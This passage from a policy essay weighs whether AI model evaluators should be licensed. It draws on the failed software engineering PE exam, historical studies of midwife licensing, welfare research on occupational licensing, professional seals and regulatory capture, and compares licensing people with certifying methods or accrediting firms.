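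David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, still thought the case for licensing was strong. He argued in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002) that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories, so the reasons for licensing other professions now applied to software development too. He and the ACM were partly addressing different questions, because work can be dangerous enough to deserve a licence before anyone knows how to write a good exam for it.

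### An exam with 81 candidates

The supporters eventually got their exam, which candidates first sat in 2013. NSPE, two branches of the IEEE and the Texas board developed it with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams. NCEES offered it five times to a total of 81 candidates, and 19 more registered for the sixth sitting in April 2018. NCEES then decided to drop the exam after April 2019.

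NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares it with other exams that NCEES offered once a year:

| Exam | First-time candidates in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 317 |
| Architectural engineering | 90 |
| Industrial and systems engineering | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine engineering | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological engineering | 37 |
| Software engineering | 15 |

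The software engineering exam had few candidates even though America has far more software engineers than naval architects. Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, pointed out that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. Few people with software degrees were taking the fundamentals exam, which they had to pass first. IEEE-USA calls that requirement an obstacle, since many competent software engineers haven't studied what it covers. Those who have studied that material can take a computer engineering exam, which includes some software design, instead of the software exam.

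This shows that software engineers won't take a demanding exam when they can get the same jobs without it. It doesn't show that the exam was bad, or that a compulsory licence would have failed. An optional licence for AI engineers would probably fail for the same reason, and there are far fewer model evaluators to take one. A government could make the licence compulsory so that people had to take the exam, but it would then have to know that the exam was worth passing before many people had taken it.

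### Does licensing improve the work?

The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to license midwives. Because they did so in different years, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) could compare changes in maternal deaths in states that had just introduced a licence with changes in states that hadn't.

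Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births, when the maternal death rate was roughly 650 per 100,000. With all controls included, the 95% confidence interval was about 3% to 12%. Midwives attended only around 40% of births before the First World War, so if the whole benefit went to their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18% (7.3 ÷ 40). The reduction grew from roughly 6–7% one or two years after a law took effect to 8–11% after five years or more.

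States with midwife licensing laws might also have been improving hygiene in other ways. To check, the researchers looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Licensing had no clear effect on either. Before the laws passed, maternal deaths had not been falling faster in those states than elsewhere.

The licence's requirements also seem to have mattered. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required them to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam. Licensing was more strongly linked to fewer deaths in states that required an exam or graduation from a recognised school, according to NBER's *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. The link was strongest in cities, possibly because officials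 enforced the law better there.

This result is encouraging because midwives had been unregulated, as AI engineers are now. But the midwives' examiners already knew which practices would save lives, such as washing hands, avoiding unnecessary internal examinations and calling a doctor when complications began. Licensing spread that knowledge and perhaps kept out people who ignored it. Licensing could help AI engineering in the same way only if the profession had comparable knowledge to spread.

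Kiser (2024) found a different result for modern midwives, using American birth records from 1989 to 2021. When states began to license midwives who weren't nurses, home births rose by 20–30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave mothers more choice of provider, so finding no harm is a mildly good result. But the study offers no evidence that a new licence raises quality in a modern health system where most other providers are already licensed.

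Outside medicine, the evidence is less favourable to licensing. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large website where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. Customers gave more weight to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the site had verified a licence. Where state licensing was stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

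Licensing is easier to justify when customers can't judge the work, and easier still when mistakes harm other people. Reviews would be a much worse guide to model evaluators than to bathroom contractors. Homeowners can see whether a new bathroom leaks, but a developer may be pleased with an evaluator who missed a problem.

The broadest estimate comes from *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022), which compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and the hours each person worked but reduced the number of people employed. Customers valued the licensed service more, but by only 80% of the increase in price, so a $10 increase left them about $2 worse off. Workers also lost, because their higher wages covered only 60% of the cost of the required training.

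Overall, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that these occupations created for workers and customers, and workers bore 70% of the loss. This is a strong reason not to license an occupation merely because its members want more status.

The study's estimate is less informative about frontier AI, for two reasons. First, when states disagree about licensing an occupation, it is usually a marginal case, and the published version, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in US States* (2023), finds that the effects look better in occupations that more states license. Second, the estimate measures what workers and customers gain and lose. If a competent evaluator stops the release of a model that would have helped somebody build a biological weapon, most of the people who benefit are neither workers in the occupation nor its customers.

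### Nobody agrees on the right way to do it

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, has argued for treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases but is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers, because he thinks their field is too new and has too little consensus. Sharma, by contrast, thinks making AI engineering a profession would force it to develop standards, and she points out that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work.

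Sharma doesn't expect complete standards at the start. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an earlier and shorter version of her case, she suggests beginning with crude rules against the worst practices, and complains that some people build models without a rudimentary understanding of the statistics involved. This is a good but incomplete answer. Evaluators already agree that they shouldn't adjust a model's settings on the questions used for its final score, and that they should check what the model can access before they run it. An examiner could fail people who don't know these things without first settling how to count a model's cheating.

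The difficulty with licensing is that people must follow an outdated rule or break the law, whereas employers can ignore an outdated voluntary certificate. Sharma knows this danger from medicine, where some legislatures wrote practice guidelines into statute and patients could no longer challenge them as substandard. She wants a licensing board to write the standards instead. A board would be faster than a legislature, but the boards behind the software exam were used to revising exams every three years, and model evaluators may need new exercises every few months.

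Knight and Leveson also worried that lawsuits would take the decision away from engineers. Insurers would advise engineers to avoid whatever juries had punished, and good practice might gradually become whatever kept premiums down. Sharma relies on expert witnesses to prevent this. Their testimony would help when an engineer had clearly followed or broken an accepted rule, but two respected evaluators could disagree in court about nearly any result that depended on judgement.

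### Who is responsible for a team's work?

Hundreds of people may work on one frontier model. If each is responsible for only a small part, licensing them might still leave a court or disciplinary board with nobody to hold responsible.

Sharma bases the answer on the 1981 collapse of walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the design that he wasn't managing, and assumed that somebody else would catch any mistake. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected his argument that each engineer answered only for their own part. It held that the engineer who approves the final design with their seal is responsible for all of it.

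An AI profession could adopt the same rule and make whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. This would also make licensing much more practical, because a company releasing a model might need only a few licensed engineers instead of hundreds. In American construction, only the person who authorises a design for submission to the state needs a licence, however many people worked on it.

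A professional seal doesn't ensure that the person who signs off understands all the work it covers. A structural engineer can ask for the calculations behind a beam and have another engineer check them. However, the person approving a frontier model may be relying on thousands of transcripts sorted by one AI system and code written by another. If the company allows two days for approval, that person has little time to check this work, and the seal mostly serves to assign blame.

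The rule would work better if the signer had a legal right to see the evidence and to delay the release, and if specialists signed for the parts they had checked. The signer would still have to ask whether those parts worked together, as the engineer in Kansas City should have done. An outside evaluator could hold a similar seal for the evaluation alone, which is easier to vouch for.

### Capture and barriers to entry

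A licensing board needs people who understand the work, and most of those people have friends, shares or job prospects at the companies involved. They may set low standards to protect colleagues, or high ones to keep out competitors. Sharma describes both problems in medicine, along with state boards that lack the staff and money to monitor doctors properly.

As protections, she suggests that half the engineers on the board could be people who no longer practise, that the board could also include members of the public, and that a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rules. American competition law already provides some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, a dentist-controlled body that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. State boards controlled by members of the profession they regulate can now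 face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them.

These measures would deal with open protectionism better than with shared assumptions. A retired engineer may think about evaluation as her former colleagues do, and the public members would need somebody to explain the technical questions. Appointing statisticians and security testers who have no AI career to protect would help, though they would need time to learn how language models fail.

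Licences also keep people out even when the board behaves well. Many able programmers are self-taught, and some couldn't afford a compulsory degree or a year of supervised work. Turner and Goodman reply that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, because customers would trust British AI more and the country could compete on quality. They may be right, but they give no figures to support this.

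Sharma's better reply is that an individual's licence is portable. If the government licensed companies or models, talented people would have to gather at the few companies that could get approval. An engineer with her own licence could leave one of those companies and show the licence to investors in a new one. But portability helps only people who already have a licence, and a large company can pay for its staff's courses and insurance more easily than a new one can. Knight and Leveson noted that in some professions malpractice insurance could cost as much as $50,000 a year, even for somebody with a good record.

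For evaluators, the main drawback of licensing would be delay. If only a few dozen people are qualified to assess candidates, a compulsory licence could leave good evaluators waiting for months while developers released models that nobody independent had tested. A board could let existing evaluators keep working under temporary permission, but if it gave this to everybody, it would for a while be licensing people it had not examined.

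### People, methods or firms

Governments that don't license individuals can still certify the method an evaluator uses or accredit the firm that employs her.

| What somebody checks | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Tests judgement, and stays with somebody who changes employer | Whether she gets enough time, access and computing power |
| The method | Makes results from different evaluators easier to compare | Careless use, and new behaviour that the method wasn't designed to find |
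| The firm | Covers security, insurance, conflicts of interest and internal review | Whether the particular people on the job are any good |

Knight and Leveson listed independent inspection and certification of software among the alternatives to licensing engineers. Certifying methods is attractive where the product changes slowly. A standard test for a pacemaker may stay useful for years, but one for an AI model's capabilities may be too easy within months. Some steps in testing last longer, such as holding back test items or comparing a grader's marks with human ones, so a certified method could cover those and leave the choice of tasks open.

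Accrediting a firm covers things that no individual controls. An evaluator can't guarantee that her employer will store an unreleased model safely or turn down a client who provides half its income. A firm can also have a second team check the work. But accreditors need a standard to inspect firms against, and the well-known evaluator named on an accredited firm's report may have already left. Illinois requires a competent audit firm but doesn't say who should decide which firms qualify.

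The British government compared the three approaches in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance and decided to begin with professional certification or registration, which would be voluntary at first and much less restrictive than a licence. Starting with people is probably right, because skilled people can adapt when a method goes out of date, and a firm's accreditation is worth little unless someone can tell whether its staff are competent.

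The roadmap assigned the first tasks to a group of outside organisations, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which began work in June 2026. These tasks are to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and guidance on the information that assurance providers need from the companies they examine.

The skills framework is the part most likely to improve evaluations, provided it describes tasks an assessor can watch someone do, as a nuclear plant's task list does. The guidance on information also matters, because even a competent evaluator can't check logs that the developer won't show her. The code of ethics will be easier to write than the other two but harder to enforce, since someone who breaks a voluntary code doesn't lose the right to work.

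The consortium may also have to decide who awards any resulting certificate. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *Going pro?* thought their own organisation was best placed to do so, which is a good reason not to let any one of them make the final decision alone.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. Accrediting auditors helps, but the result also depends on who chooses and pays them, what they are allowed to see and what happens after they find a problem. If a developer can dismiss evaluators for unwelcome results, licensing may make them more skilled but no freer to report what they find.

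*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels show how strong a conclusion an audit can support, which an auditor's certificate doesn't. They could also help decide which skills auditors must prove they have. Someone checking a few stated claims in two weeks needs good evaluation skills, while a team looking for deliberate deception also needs investigators and security specialists.

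If a government wants a licence, it could start by requiring one only for people who sign the evaluations that the law requires before a model's release. Few people would need it, their work affects the public, and developers can't be relied on to choose strict evaluators. Engineers, researchers and students could still build and test models without a licence. The government should first offer the exam as a voluntary certificate and test whether people who pass catch more planted faults than those who fail. Nobody did this for software engineers before offering them a licence.
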